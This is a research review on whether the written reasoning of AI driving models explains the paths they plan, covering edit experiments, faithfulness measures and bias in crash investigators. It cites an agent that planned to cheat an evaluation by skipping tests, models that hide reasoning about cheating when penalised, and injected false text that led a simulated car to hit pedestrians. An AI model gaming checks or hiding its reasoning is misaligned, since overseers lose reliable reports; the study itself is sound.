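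It can be impossible to tell a caption from a trace by its wording. Anyone with the crash images could ask an AI model why the car braked and get a fluent answer. The driving model can also produce captions. ORION's training questions, for example, include "What was my driving behavior in the previous frame?" The answer describes the past, even though it comes from the model that drove the car. To establish that a sentence is a trace, an investigator needs proof of when the model generated it and which path followed.

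An explanation for passengers has to be short and simple, so its designers may leave out doubts and technical details that an investigator would want. A message to remote staff can leave out the car's planned actions. For example, the question the Waymo sent in Austin did not include what the car would do with the answer.

### What developers say the text is for

Nvidia gives three main reasons for having a driving model write text. The text could improve safety, partly through "runtime safety cross-checks and monitoring". It also makes the model's decisions easier to interpret and gives developers more to use in training. Nvidia does not list crash investigation among its main reasons.

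Developers of other models make similar claims. Fu and colleagues base their claim of "surprising interpretability" for ORION on examples in which the path follows the stated reasoning. A survey of the field, *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025), credits these models with clear advantages in interpretability but lists aligning reasoning with continuous control as a remaining core challenge. Interpretability depends heavily on that alignment, because readable text explains the driving only if the two are connected.

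Nvidia also presents evidence that reasoning improves performance. In difficult scenes, Alpamayo-R1's predicted paths were about 12 percent closer to the recorded driving than those of a version that produced no text. In 75 simulated scenarios, it left the drivable area in 11 percent of runs, compared with 17 percent for the other version. Close encounters with other road users fell from 4 to 3 percent, but the margins of error were 2 to 3 points, so that difference may be due to chance.

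Foutter and colleagues distinguish functional reasoning, which improves performance, from faithful reasoning, which reflects the process that produced the action. An investigator needs faithful reasoning. Better driving does not show that a model's reasoning is faithful, because writing text could help the model drive better even if the cause it names had no effect on the path.

Nvidia's idea of runtime checks is promising for investigators because the checks work even if the reasoning text doesn't give the true reason for the car's path. If the text describes a stop but the path continues through the intersection, something has gone wrong. A stored record of that mismatch would show investigators where to look.

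### Which cars run these models

The published work on these three models does not show which cars on sale in 2026, if any, run them. Nvidia's test vehicle running Alpamayo-R1 drove on city streets without human intervention. Zhou and colleagues tested AutoVLA on recorded driving and in simulation, and describe producing about one path per second as near real time. Fu and colleagues evaluated ORION mainly in simulation and say its computing demands limit its use in real-time driving. Their paper is evidence that Xiaomi's car business was researching such models in 2025, but it does not show that the SU7 in Anhui was running one.

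Computing demands were still an obstacle in November 2026, when Kim and colleagues called them a critical challenge for real-time use. They removed 39 percent of Alpamayo 1.5's parameters, which made the model 1.37 times as fast.

According to Nvidia, many VLA driving models do no explicit reasoning, so an investigator who learned from a carmaker that its cars use a VLA still would not know whether they write out any reasoning. The investigator would have to ask the carmaker whether the installed version generates text, whether it does so for every path, and whether the car saves that text.

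None of the papers on the three models describes a car or a company storing the text for use after a crash. The text would take up little space. If a car wrote 40 tokens ten times a second, 20 seconds of text would come to roughly 40 kilobytes, about as much as two of the small road images that the Ford in Philadelphia saved, if those were uncompressed and in black and white. But for a complete record of what went into the path, the car would also have to keep the images and motion data that the model used.

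## Whether the stated reason is what moved the car

If the car in the imagined crash had saved the sentence "I slow because of the bicycle", its images and speed data could confirm that there was a bicycle and that the car slowed, but not that the bicycle caused the slowing. Researchers have tested that link in driving models by changing the text or the images and measuring the effect on the path.

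### What faithfulness means

Faithfulness is the degree to which a trace reflects the process that produced the action. An investigator can judge a trace's plausibility, or how convincing it seems, by reading it, and a developer can measure its usefulness for driving by comparing the model's driving with and without it. Measuring faithfulness requires a different experiment, because faithfulness depends on what the model would have done if the text had been different.

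Foutter and colleagues define it through an intervention. Someone overwrites one step of the trace, and the later steps and the action must change to fit. Take a trace with a scene description c₁, a justification c₂ and a decision c₃. If someone replaces the justification with c₂′, a faithful model must satisfy:

p(a | do(c₂ = c₂′), x, c₁) = the average of p(a | c₃) over the decisions c₃ that follow from c₂′

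The left side is the probability of a path a when someone forces the new justification on the model, which is what "do" means here. The inputs x, including the images, appear only on the left. So once the justification is fixed, the images have no further effect on the path.

If someone changed the justification in the imagined crash from "the cyclist is crossing" to "the road is clear", a model that met this definition would drive on, even though its cameras still showed the cyclist. That would be dangerous, and models whose path generators can use the images directly do not meet the definition. For an investigator, faithfulness is therefore a matter of degree, which depends on how far the path moves when the meaning of the text changes and whether it moves the way the new text describes.

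Foutter and colleagues consider this experiment impractical as a training target, so they also use a weaker test, consistency. A judge compares five pairs: the image with the scene description, the description with the justification, the justification with the decision, the decision with the path, and the justification with the path. A trace is consistent only if the two items in every pair agree.

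They show that a faithful model always produces consistent traces if the judge makes no mistakes. When each step comes only from the one before it, the path has to fit the text. An inconsistent trace is therefore evidence that something besides the text shaped the path.

Consistency between a model's reasoning traces and the car's path does not show that the traces affected the path. If the model can choose a path without using its written reasoning, all its traces could be consistent with the path even if none of them affected it.

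### Editing the text

Manalu and colleagues carried out the intervention on AutoVLA, ORION, Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo 1.5. They kept each model's images and other inputs the same, replaced its text with an edited version, and had it generate a new path. They then measured the average distance between matching points on the old and new paths.

A path can shift a little when the wording changes, even if the meaning doesn't. To allow for this, they also had an AI model paraphrase each text and subtracted the shift the paraphrase caused. The table shows the remaining shift in meters. For comparison, the last row shows the shift when they blanked the camera images.

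| Change | Alpamayo 1.5 | Alpamayo-R1 | AutoVLA | ORION |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rewrite the decision | 0.639 | 0.483 | 0.261 | −0.018 |
| Negate the decision with a template | 0.600 | 0.101 | 0.037 | 0.107 |
| Insert a decision from another scene | 0.475 | 0.070 | 0.112 | 0.022 |
| Replace the text with filler | 0.098 | 0.027 | 0.440 | 0.194 |
| Delete the text | 0.005 | 0.219 | 0.667 | 0.178 |
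| Blank the cameras | 3.28 | 3.24 | 2.58 | 2.41 |

The figures for Alpamayo and AutoVLA come from 349 real driving events in an Nvidia dataset, and those for ORION come from 799 scenes in the DriveLM dataset. Deletion and filler again had the largest effects when AutoVLA was tested on DriveLM.

A typical rewrite turned "nudge right" for a truck on the left into "nudge left" for a truck on the right. Such rewrites moved Alpamayo 1.5's path by 0.639 meters on average, about 19 percent as far as blanking the cameras did (3.28 meters).

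This does not mean that the text determines 19 percent of the path, because blanking the cameras is a much more drastic change than altering a sentence. It may be more informative to compare the shift in the path with the shift the new text calls for. A car at 30 mph covers about 86 meters in the 6.4 seconds of an Alpamayo path, or 43 meters if it brakes steadily to a stop over that time. If the text changed from "keep speed" to "stop" and the path matched it, the path would therefore end about 43 meters short. The rewrites moved the endpoint by only 2.1 meters on average, which is far too little for a stop but would be plenty for a nudge. The average covers both kinds of edit.

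Deleting Alpamayo 1.5's text had almost no more effect than paraphrasing it. So false text can push the path off course, but the model can mostly plan the path without its own text, probably because the images already lead it to much the same decision.

AutoVLA and ORION showed the opposite pattern. Deleting their text or replacing it with filler shifted their paths more than changing its meaning did. Changing the decision stated in ORION's text had no more effect than a paraphrase. Both models seem to depend much more on having some text in that position than on what it means.

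### Whether the path moves the right way

The average distance does not show direction. A path that moves half a meter after someone changes "keep speed" to "slow" might have become longer instead of shorter. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) also measured direction in *VLADriveBench*. In a driving simulator, they replaced the text from ORION and the two Alpamayo models with their own. As a control, they removed each model's text and put it back, which changed nothing.

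On an empty road, text that called for braking for a pedestrian shortened the distance Alpamayo 1.5 planned to cover in the next two seconds by 0.35 meters. Text about a stopped car shortened it by 0.39 meters, and text that called for acceleration lengthened it by 0.08 meters. With the text about a stopped car in place at every step, the effect added up, and after 5.9 seconds the simulated car had traveled 20 meters less, about a third of the route.

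The researchers then put real obstacles on the simulated road and inserted text saying the road was clear. With this text, Alpamayo 1.5 hit a pedestrian standing near the curb in all four trials and one standing in the middle of the road in three of four. The text had no effect when a stopped car blocked the lane. Without the text, the model always stopped. The text seems to matter most when the obstacle is hard to see.

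Nvidia trained Alpamayo on real camera images, which look different from a simulator's. This mismatch probably makes the model rely less on images and more on text, so Nguyen and colleagues treat the size of their effects as an upper bound. The mismatch is less likely to explain the direction of the effects.

On another empty route, Alpamayo 1.5 got stuck in all four trials while generating text about speed bumps and animals that did not exist. When the researchers replaced this text with an instruction to accelerate, the model finished the route every time. An investigator who found the original text in a log would have a false description of the road, but the text would probably still explain why the car had stopped.

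ORION's text also affected its path, but not through the meaning of the words. The researchers took text that had accompanied braking and inserted it throughout a drive. This shortened the planned distance over the next three seconds by 0.44 meters on average. Shuffling the words at random shortened the distance by 0.43 meters, and repeating the single word "depicts" shortened it by 0.85 meters. Text that called for acceleration made ORION brake more.

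In their argument about consistency, Foutter and colleagues assume that a path that depends on the text will also make sense given that text. ORION's path depends partly on the text, but someone who read the text could not predict how it affects the path.

Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) got a different result for Alpamayo 1.5 in *CausalDriveBench*. When they replaced its reasoning with texts that called for contradictory maneuvers, its path did not change at all. But they ran this test on only one scene, so it doesn't show how often the text has no effect. The result is compatible with the other two studies if the text's influence varies by scene, as the trials with the pedestrian and the stopped car suggest it does.

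### Changing what is on the road

Testing whether the bicycle itself mattered requires removing it from the camera images, not just editing the text. Manalu and colleagues did this for objects that the driving models had named in their own text. They used an image-editing model to erase each object, along with its shadow and reflections, from every camera view, and then had the driving model write new text and plan a new path. They prepared edited images for 157 objects named by Alpamayo 1.5, 164 named by Alpamayo-R1 and 104 named by AutoVLA.

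The new text never described the erased object as still present or relevant, so the text does depend on the images. The planned path did not always follow the new text. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5's original text gave a stopped truck on the left as the reason for nudging right. With the truck erased, the text gave a vehicle entering from the right as the reason for nudging left, but the planned path was nearly the same. Since the path barely changed without the truck, the truck cannot have been the whole reason for it. Manalu and colleagues do not report how often this happened.

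Foutter and colleagues did the reverse and added hazards, such as fires, oncoming vehicles and falling cyclists, to 66 images of German roads. Alpamayo 1.5 wrote an appropriate response in 17 percent of the scenes and planned an appropriate path in 15 percent. Both were appropriate, and the text explained the path, in only 5 percent. The text therefore failed to properly explain about two thirds of the appropriate paths. In one scene, the model wrote that it would yield to a cyclist, then steered without slowing down. The hazards were AI-generated and an AI model, Google's Gemini, judged the responses, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

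Understanding what matters in a scene and driving well may also be largely separate skills. Chembu and colleagues asked 13 models more than 7,000 questions, such as whether the car would still have proceeded if the light had been red. A model's accuracy on the questions barely correlated with the error in its paths (−0.1). Alpamayo 1.5 answered 37 percent correctly, below the 46 percent expected from guessing, but only three models had a lower path error. The benchmark counts answers in the wrong format as incorrect, which may explain part of Alpamayo's low accuracy.

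### Matching the words without using them

Manalu and colleagues also compared text and path when nobody had edited anything. In scenes where a model's text committed to going left or right, they checked which side the path ended on. AutoVLA's path ended on the stated side in 187 of 202 scenes (93 percent) on DriveLM and 66 of 74 (89 percent) on the Nvidia dataset. Alpamayo 1.5's path did so in 71 of 155 scenes (46 percent), and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121 (49 percent), about the same as a coin toss.

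This is compatible with the editing experiment, in which AutoVLA hardly responded to changes in meaning, because two outputs can agree when they share a source. AutoVLA receives the images and an instruction such as "turn left" before it writes anything. The instruction can put the word "left" into the text and, separately, a left turn into the path. If someone then changes the text to "right", the car still turns left because the instruction and images have not changed.

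Training on explanations that already fit the recorded action encourages this kind of agreement, because AutoVLA could learn to match both its text and its path to the recording without learning to use one to produce the other. The instruction's role is a likely explanation for the match, but Manalu and colleagues did not test which of AutoVLA's inputs accounts for it.

In Nguyen and colleagues' simulator, ORION's text and actions agreed about whether to speed up, slow down or hold speed at least 74 percent of the time in every scenario. Alpamayo 1.5's agreement fell to 13 percent when a stopped car was at medium range. The researchers attribute such declines to timing, because the model slowed early and was already crawling while its text still called for slowing down. An investigator who judged the models by this agreement would trust ORION's text more, even though the meaning of the text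 affects the driving only in Alpamayo 1.5.

### "Nudge left" on a curving road

Alpamayo's 71 out of 155 also depends on how Manalu and colleagues measured a match. They checked which side of the car's initial heading the path ended on. This is a fair test of "turn left" at an intersection but a poor test of "nudge left", because a nudge may shift the car by only a meter or two and a curve in the road can shift it much more. At 22 mph on a gentle bend with a 500-meter radius, a car that stays in the center of its lane ends up about 4 meters to one side after 6.4 seconds.

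In an example from *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026), Alpamayo 1.5 wrote "Nudge left due to the trash bin encroaching into our lane", and its path ended 6.58 meters to the right. The lane itself bent to the right, and the car did nudge left within it by 1.5 meters, from 0.96 meters right of the lane's center to 0.54 meters left of it. The endpoint measure would still count this as a contradiction. To avoid this problem, Foutter and colleagues told the AI model that labeled their data not to treat sideways movement on a curving road as evidence of a maneuver.

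Curves in the road may not explain the whole result. If roads curve left about as often as right, the curves should roughly cancel out over many scenes, and the paths labeled "left" should still end farther left than those labeled "right". For Alpamayo 1.5, the median difference was only 0.01 meters, possibly because a nudge is temporary. A car that moves around a trash bin and returns to the center of its lane within 6.4 seconds ends where it would have ended anyway.

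AutoVLA's high score on the same Nvidia dataset is only weak evidence that the roads are not to blame, because its text named a side in just 74 scenes there, compared with 155 for Alpamayo 1.5. On DriveLM, AutoVLA's left and right paths ended about 7 meters apart, which suggests that its text names a direction mostly for real turns, where the endpoint measure works well.

Yu and colleagues had people compare text and path with the road in view. From 150 Alpamayo 1.5 outputs, they first set aside 50 with unsound text. Most of these mentioned something the images did not support, such as a vehicle ahead that was actually in the next lane. In 74 of the other 100, the path carried out the stated maneuver.

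The 74 percent match rate is not a rate for ordinary driving, because the researchers chose scenes for variety, one person labeled most of the sample, and the sample includes easy statements such as keeping the lane. It is still better evidence of how often Alpamayo 1.5 does what it writes than the 46 percent from endpoints. A match rate does not show that the text caused the path.

A mismatch can still be useful to an investigator. Of the 26 paths that did not match the text, 7 were unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 that did. Yu and colleagues also tested whether AI models could find the mismatches automatically. The best one, Claude Opus 5.5, found 21 of the 26 with 4 false alarms when given the car's position relative to the lane. Without that information, it found 18 with 15 false alarms. So a log that contains the text and the path but not the shape of the road would make more matching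 paths look like mismatches.

### The car's own motion as a hidden cause

If the text did not determine the path, something other than the images may have. In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) trained their own driving models on about 50,000 samples of recorded driving, leaving out different inputs each time, and scored the models on planning in simulation.

| What the model had | Score |
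| --- | --- |
| Images, reasoning text, and data on its own motion and route | 92.4 |
| Images and data on its own motion and route, without reasoning text | 92.6 |
| Only data on its own motion and route | 92.5 |
| Images and reasoning text, without data on its own motion or route | 79.2 |

A model that could not see the road scored as well as one that could. The scores cover three seconds of driving, and over such a short time a car mostly continues what it was already doing, so a model can score well by extending the car's recent motion.

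Song and colleagues then replaced the decision in the full model's text with an incompatible one from another scene, and the score, now 92.2, barely changed. They also mirrored the record of the car's recent sideways movement, so that a merge from the left looked like one from the right. The planned path switched direction, but in every output they inspected, the text still contained a correct argument for the original direction.

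They conclude that the reasoning is a byproduct of training and does not drive the plan. This conclusion fits their own models, but a blind model could pass the benchmark they used, so it does not carry over directly to other models. In Manalu and colleagues' tests, blanking the cameras moved the paths of all four models by more than 2 meters on average, so those models use camera input.

Even so, an investigator should consider the car's own motion as a possible cause. The reasons recorded in these studies' traces are mostly things on the road. If a car drifted right because it had already been drifting right, the recorded reason might still be a truck.

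### What training can change

Since training produced these gaps, different training might close them, but better driving alone does not seem to be enough. Foutter and colleagues compared Alpamayo before and after the training stage that rewards good outputs. An annotator reviewed 200 samples and judged whether the two versions gave meaningfully different reasons and whether each reason fit the scene.

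The later version often planned more accurate paths even where its text was unchanged or worse. Its sideways accuracy improved most reliably where its text had also improved, but Foutter and colleagues call the overall link weak and inconclusive. The comparison does not test what caused any particular path.

They next trained their own driving model with a reward for consistency. A smaller AI model, which they named Pinocchio, checked the same five pairs in each trace. On about 20,000 scenes from Germany, 61.4 percent of the resulting traces passed all the checks. The figure was 43.4 percent for a version rewarded only for accurate paths and 57.5 percent for one whose reasoning another AI model had graded against expert reasoning. Path error was about 4 percent higher with the consistency training than with training for accuracy alone.

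Gemini graded the final results and also labeled the examples used to train Pinocchio to recognize consistency, so part of the gain may come from learning to produce outputs that Gemini rates highly. Gemini's grades agreed with those of most human annotators in 87 to 95 percent of cases. In 7.6 percent of scenes with added hazards, the new model's text and path both responded to the hazard and the text accounted for the path, compared with 4.6 percent for Alpamayo 1.5. With 66 images, that is a difference of about two scenes.

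A model rewarded for consistency between its text and its path can earn the reward in two ways. Its path can change to follow the text, or its text can change to better describe a path it would have taken anyway. Only the first would help an investigator. The second could do harm, because it would remove the mismatches that reveal an unreliable trace, even though the text would have no more influence on the path than before.

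The two Alpamayo versions offer better evidence that training can strengthen the link, because researchers edited the text of both. Negating the decision moved Alpamayo 1.5's path by 0.600 meters but Alpamayo-R1's by only 0.101 meters. Nguyen and colleagues likewise found effects three to five times weaker in R1. Manalu and colleagues say the only difference between the two is that 1.5 received extra training with rewards, but according to Nguyen and colleagues, 1.5 also has a stronger language model and more training data. The rewards may therefore explain only part of the improvement.

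A stronger link between the text and the driving also makes false text more dangerous. False text made Alpamayo 1.5 hit pedestrians it would otherwise have stopped for. ORION's text has little influence on its driving, so mistakes in the text are less dangerous, but the text also explains little about what the car did. Nguyen and colleagues suggest detecting false statements before they reach the path generator, or limiting how much the text can influence safety-critical actions.

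The need for speed may lead developers to accept a weaker link between a model's stated reasoning and the car's actions. Some developers use written reasoning mainly in training and run a faster model in the car. According to the survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), such a model may keep the improvement in driving but not the faithfulness of the reasoning.

### Reasons that leave something out

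Researchers have tested whether the written reasoning of language models that do not drive mentions what changed their answers. In a common test, a researcher adds a hint to a question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A." If the model switches to that answer and its reasoning does not mention the professor, the researcher counts the reasoning as unfaithful. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) used such hints. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez et al., 2025) argued that written reasoning needs further checks against what happens inside the model.

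Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, repeated the hint test on three fairly small models. In at least 80 percent of the cases where the hint changed the answer, the reasoning did not mention the hint. But they argue that reasoning that omits a factor may be incomplete without being false, because a short text has to leave out most of what influenced an answer.

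To test this, they put an ellipsis in place of the reasoning that had omitted the hint. In many experiments this changed more than 20 percent of the answers, so the text had mattered even though it did not mention the hint. They also had the models write their reasoning repeatedly. Within 16 attempts, one model mentioned the professor at least once in nearly 90 percent of cases. The models rarely mentioned hints hidden in the question's formatting, however many attempts they made. Zaman and Srivastava claim only that leaving out a factor does not prove written reasoning unfaithful, not that all written reasoning is faithful.

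The same reply applies to driving, because Alpamayo's usual single sentence cannot list everything that shaped a path. If a car slowed for both a red light and a cyclist, a trace that named only the light would be incomplete but not false. An investigator who took it as the full explanation could wrongly conclude that the software had missed the cyclist. The model might have included the cyclist on another attempt, but the log would contain only the sentence it generated on the night of the crash.

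## How a written explanation can sway an investigator

An investigator who opens the log of the imagined crash already knows that the car hit the cyclist. If the log contains the sentence "I slow because of the red light", the investigator has an explanation before studying the images or speed data, and may find it hard to set aside when reading the rest of the file. Psychologists have tested how early information affects fingerprint examiners, workplace investigators and police officers. More recently, researchers have tested how people read the reasoning text of AI models.

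### Anchoring, hindsight bias and confirmation bias

Anchoring is the influence that the first figure or explanation a person sees has on their later judgments. Tesla's statement on the Mountain View crash stressed that Huang's hands were off the wheel in the final seconds. Someone who read that first might still think of him as barely involved in the driving, even after learning that the car had detected his hands on the wheel for more than half of the last minute.

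*Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) defines the term as the tendency to see an event as more predictable once its outcome is known. In the police test drive in Tempe, an officer spotted a colleague with a bicycle from far away. This is good evidence of what was visible, but an officer who knows how the crash happened has a reason to look for a person near the median, which the safety driver did not have. A reader who forgets this could overestimate how obvious the danger was.

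According to Roese and Vohs, people show more hindsight bias when they have a good story about what happened, and more for events with a simple causal explanation than for ambiguous ones. A reasoning trace supplies a simple causal explanation, so it could increase an investigator's hindsight bias.

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports an existing belief and discount the rest. The Tempe car slowed slightly before the crash because of a planned right turn, but an investigator who believed the software had responded to the woman could have taken the slowing as support and looked no further. If the car had also produced the sentence "I slow for the pedestrian", the text and the speed would have seemed to corroborate each other, and investigators would have had less reason to look for another cause.

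### Trained examiners

Training does not remove these effects. The psychologist Itiel Dror and colleagues gave fingerprint examiners prints the examiners had already judged, and led them to believe that the suspect had confessed or had a verified alibi. Neither fact affects whether two prints match. The examiners changed 17 percent of their earlier judgments, according to *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*. A systematic review by Cooper and Meterko, cited in *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions*, found confirmation bias in 29 studies across 14 forensic disciplines.

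Reading a vehicle log is more like examining a computer drive than comparing fingerprints. Simply Forensic's *A study shows Digital forensics experts prone to bias* reports an experiment in which Sunde and Dror gave examiners a suspect's hard drive and varied the background information that came with it. The amount of evidence the examiners found tended to depend on what they had read about the case. Even those given the same information often reached different conclusions.

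*Investigating Industrial Investigators* (MacLean, 2010) has the sample closest to crash investigators: 39 professionals who investigate workplace accidents. They first read safety reports that gave a bad record to either a worker who handled tires or a tire, then wrote an explanation of how that worker or tire could have caused an accident. Next, they read an ambiguous summary of an accident and divided 100 percent of the direct cause among the worker, the tire and other factors. Some had also taken a short lesson on tunnel vision, the habit of fixing on one theory.

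| Bad safety record | Lesson on tunnel vision | Cause assigned to worker | Cause assigned to tire |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worker | No | 69% | 16% |
| Tire | No | 26% | 51% |
| Worker | Yes | 32% | 32% |
| Tire | Yes | 41% | 29% |

Without the lesson, the warm-up largely determined which cause the investigators favored. They then received two more pieces of evidence, one against the worker and one against the tire. On average, they rated both as slightly supporting what they already thought. The new evidence still had some effect, as the gap in the share assigned to the worker fell from 42 percentage points to 16 in the groups without the lesson.

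Each group had only 6 to 12 people, so the exact percentages could easily have been different. The participants also worked alone, online, for a $6 gift certificate and a chance at $100, while an NTSB team has a year or more and can order tests. But the warm-up is worryingly similar to reading a trace, because in both cases the investigator has a worked-out explanation before seeing most of the evidence.

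Knowing how badly an event ended can also change who gets the blame. In *Investigators are human too*, Lea, Budworth and colleagues (2025) gave 212 people descriptions of hospital incidents and varied only what happened to the patient. Participants rated the staff about a quarter of a point more responsible, on a five-point scale, when the patient died than when the patient came to little or no harm. Among the 41 participants with expertise in patient safety, 10 chose a punitive recommendation after a death and 6 after little or no harm. The effect was small, and weaker in experts. These experts investigate or study accidents for a living, but they work in hospitals, where they judge colleagues in their own profession.

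### Animated reconstructions

The form of the evidence also matters. In *The Propensity Effect*, Roese, Fessel and colleagues (2006) had people judge how likely a traffic accident had been, using either a computer animation or text with diagrams. Hindsight bias was more than twice as strong with the animation. According to *The Psychologist*, the researchers warn that a clear animation can create "a biased feeling of knowing".

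They were interested in jurors, and a professional investigator should be better than a juror at judging how much of an animation is guesswork. Still, driving data is easy to present this way, as Tesla's augmented video of the Key Largo crash shows. A manufacturer could easily add the reasoning text to such a video as a caption, so that viewers would read a stated cause while watching the crash.

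### Reading an AI model's reasoning

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested whether reasoning text helps people notice that an AI model is wrong. High-school graduates judged the model's answers to hard questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Most of the graduates could not solve the questions themselves. Each person saw eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgment. Groups of 25 saw different kinds of explanation.

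| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument that the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces make people accept more answers whether or not they are correct, but their figures only partly support this. People who saw the trace accepted more right answers and no more wrong ones, so they judged somewhat better overall. People who saw the arguments for and against accepted wrong answers least often, but each percentage is based on about 100 judgments, so a difference of 7 points could be due to chance.

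Their results on helpfulness are more worrying for an investigator. Participants accepted 87 percent of the answers when they said the trace had helped them understand how the model reached its answer, and 36 percent when they said it had not. Yet they judged only 56 percent of the answers correctly when they said it had helped, compared with 67 percent when they said it had not. They also said the one-sided argument had helped in this way more often than the trace (83 percent of the time, compared with 57), although a different AI model had written that argument afterwards, with no access to how the first model had worked. An investigator could likewise find a smooth caption that another model wrote from the crash video more helpful than the driving model's own terse sentence.

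These participants couldn't check the problem they were studying, whereas an investigator can compare a trace with images and measurements. Doing so helps a lot in checking a claim such as "there is a bicycle", but much less in checking a claim about cause, such as "because of the bicycle".

In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether readers can tell which part of a text influenced what came next, a question closer to the investigator's own. They took two models' reasoning on simple arithmetic problems, removed one sentence at a time, and had the model rewrite a later sentence. They then asked 80 people with university degrees to pick which of four earlier sentences had changed the later one when removed. Participants were right 29 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Neither education nor experience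 with AI made a difference.

In one example, when the researchers removed the sentence "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," the later sentence "Each sprint is 60 meters" changed. A reader would naturally guess that the later sentence depends on the earlier one that gives the length of a sprint.

The test is harsher than it looks, because a model can change its next sentence and still reach the same answer in another way. An investigator cares about what changed the car's path rather than the exact wording. But the result is consistent with experiments in which researchers edited driving models' text and found that even a meaningless repeated word could make ORION slow down. Levy and colleagues recommend investigating reasoning text as an artifact instead of taking it at face value.

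Length is another problem. Participants in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) had to find errors in reasoning texts, which many described as too long and repetitive. Different participants focused on different parts, and several could not connect premises to conclusions. Alpamayo's single sentences avoid this problem individually, but a whole log of them would still be long. A car that wrote ten a second would produce 200 in the last 20 seconds before a crash. If the sentences varied, an investigator who already favored a theory could probably find one to support it.

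In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman and Kirsh (2024) gave 232 people in a simulated driving study explanations for an automated car's behavior, some with errors. The errors lowered people's ratings of the car's driving ability, although the driving was identical. The participants were judging a ride as passengers rather than investigating a crash, but the result shows that a bad explanation doesn't always make people trust a car more than they should. If a car braked correctly for a cyclist but its trace named an animal that was not there, an investigator might think worse of the braking than it deserved.

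None of these experiments tested crash investigators on a driving model's trace. The studies of professionals used other kinds of information, and the studies of reasoning text used lay readers.

### Traces compared with witness statements

Investigators could reply that they already work with unreliable accounts. Part of the San Antonio driver's statement was wrong, but they still used it, checking what they could against the recordings and treating the rest with caution. They could treat a trace the same way, and it might occasionally contain something that no other record does. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of an OpenAI agent whose reasoning text revealed a plan to cheat in an evaluation by skipping tests of its code.

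A saved trace is better than a witness in one respect, because people revise their accounts when they learn what others have said. *Camera footage and identification testimony undermine the availability of exculpatory alibi evidence* describes experiments in which witnesses stopped supporting a suspect's true alibi after hearing that the suspect had confessed. A trace with a reliable timestamp stays as the model generated it, whatever the maker or the newspapers say later. An investigator can also rerun the model on the recorded images.

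Unlike a driver, a driving model can't answer follow-up questions from a memory of the crash. If a driver says "I braked for the bicycle", an investigator can ask where the bicycle was, and the answer draws on a memory of the event, however poor. If the investigator asked the model the same question, it would generate a new text from the question and whatever images it received. If the new text agreed with the old one, this might only mean that the model tends to write the same thing about the same scene.

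For that reason, repetition in the traces is also weaker evidence than agreement between witnesses. Two bystanders who separately report a cyclist without lights support each other, but fifty consecutive traces that mention the cyclist could all share one mistake, because they come from one model looking at nearly the same images.

Investigators also know roughly how to allow for a person's motives. A driver who faces prosecution, for example, has an obvious reason to claim they were watching the road. A driving model has no such motive, but its maker may have trained it in a way that favors convincing text. Part of Alpamayo's training rewards reasons that another AI model rates as close to a labeler's. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* also cites a finding by Baker and colleagues that penalizing models for reasoning about cheating can lead them to hide it. To judge a trace as they would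 judge a witness, investigators would therefore need to know what the training rewarded, and only the maker can tell them that.

### Reading the physical evidence first

Forensic laboratories have a procedure, called linear sequential unmasking, for information that is relevant but likely to sway the examiner. Examiners study the evidence from the scene before they see the material from a suspect. The FBI moved toward this approach partly because it had mistakenly matched a fingerprint from the 2004 Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon lawyer. An official review had found that circular reasoning contributed to the error. Dror's *Biased and Biasing* (2025) extends the principle to detectives, recommending that they watch camera recordings before they read eyewitness testimony.

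*Evaluating the validity of testimony* (Otgaar, De Beuf and colleagues, 2024) describes an expanded version of the method that puts the least biasing, most objective and most relevant information first. In a crash inquiry, the investigator would start with physical traces, speed data and plain camera images. They would then write down the possible causes before looking at the list of detected objects and, after that, the reasoning trace. They would also leave any augmented video until later, because it mixes the images with the software's interpretation of them.

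The criteria can conflict. When Otgaar and colleagues asked 52 legal psychologists how they would review a child's police interview, about a third wanted to read the transcript before watching the video, and nearly as many wanted the reverse. Some thought the video was the most accurate record, while others worried that the child's visible emotions would sway them. Crash footage is also both objective and upsetting, so there is a case for reading the numerical data before watching it.

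The evidence that order affects judgment is stronger than the evidence that prescribing an order makes findings more accurate. In *What happened and what proves you wrong?*, Lenz, Zohrevand and colleagues (2026) tested two related safeguards on 293 current and future German police officers, using a real case in which a Dutch court had convicted an innocent man. Some officers named a likely suspect, while others reconstructed two scenarios from the evidence. After reading new evidence that largely cleared the man, some listed how it supported their first answer, and others listed how it contradicted that answer.

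Both safeguards shifted the officers' proposed next steps toward collecting more evidence and testing their own theory, but neither changed how guilty they thought the suspect was. This may not show that the safeguards fail to reduce bias in judging guilt, because there may have been little bias to remove. In a pilot study, the case file had not clearly made people suspect him more than an unknown person. Most of the officers were also still in training.

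A review cited by Lenz and colleagues found that warning people about confirmation bias is not enough, and that having them consider why their theory might be wrong works better. The lesson in MacLean's experiment was mostly a warning and seemed to help, but with only 16 people in the trained groups, it is weak evidence against the review. For hindsight bias, Roese and Vohs likewise recommend considering other causes that could have led to the same outcome. An investigator who reads "because of the red light" could write down what else would have made the car slow at that moment and which record would show it.

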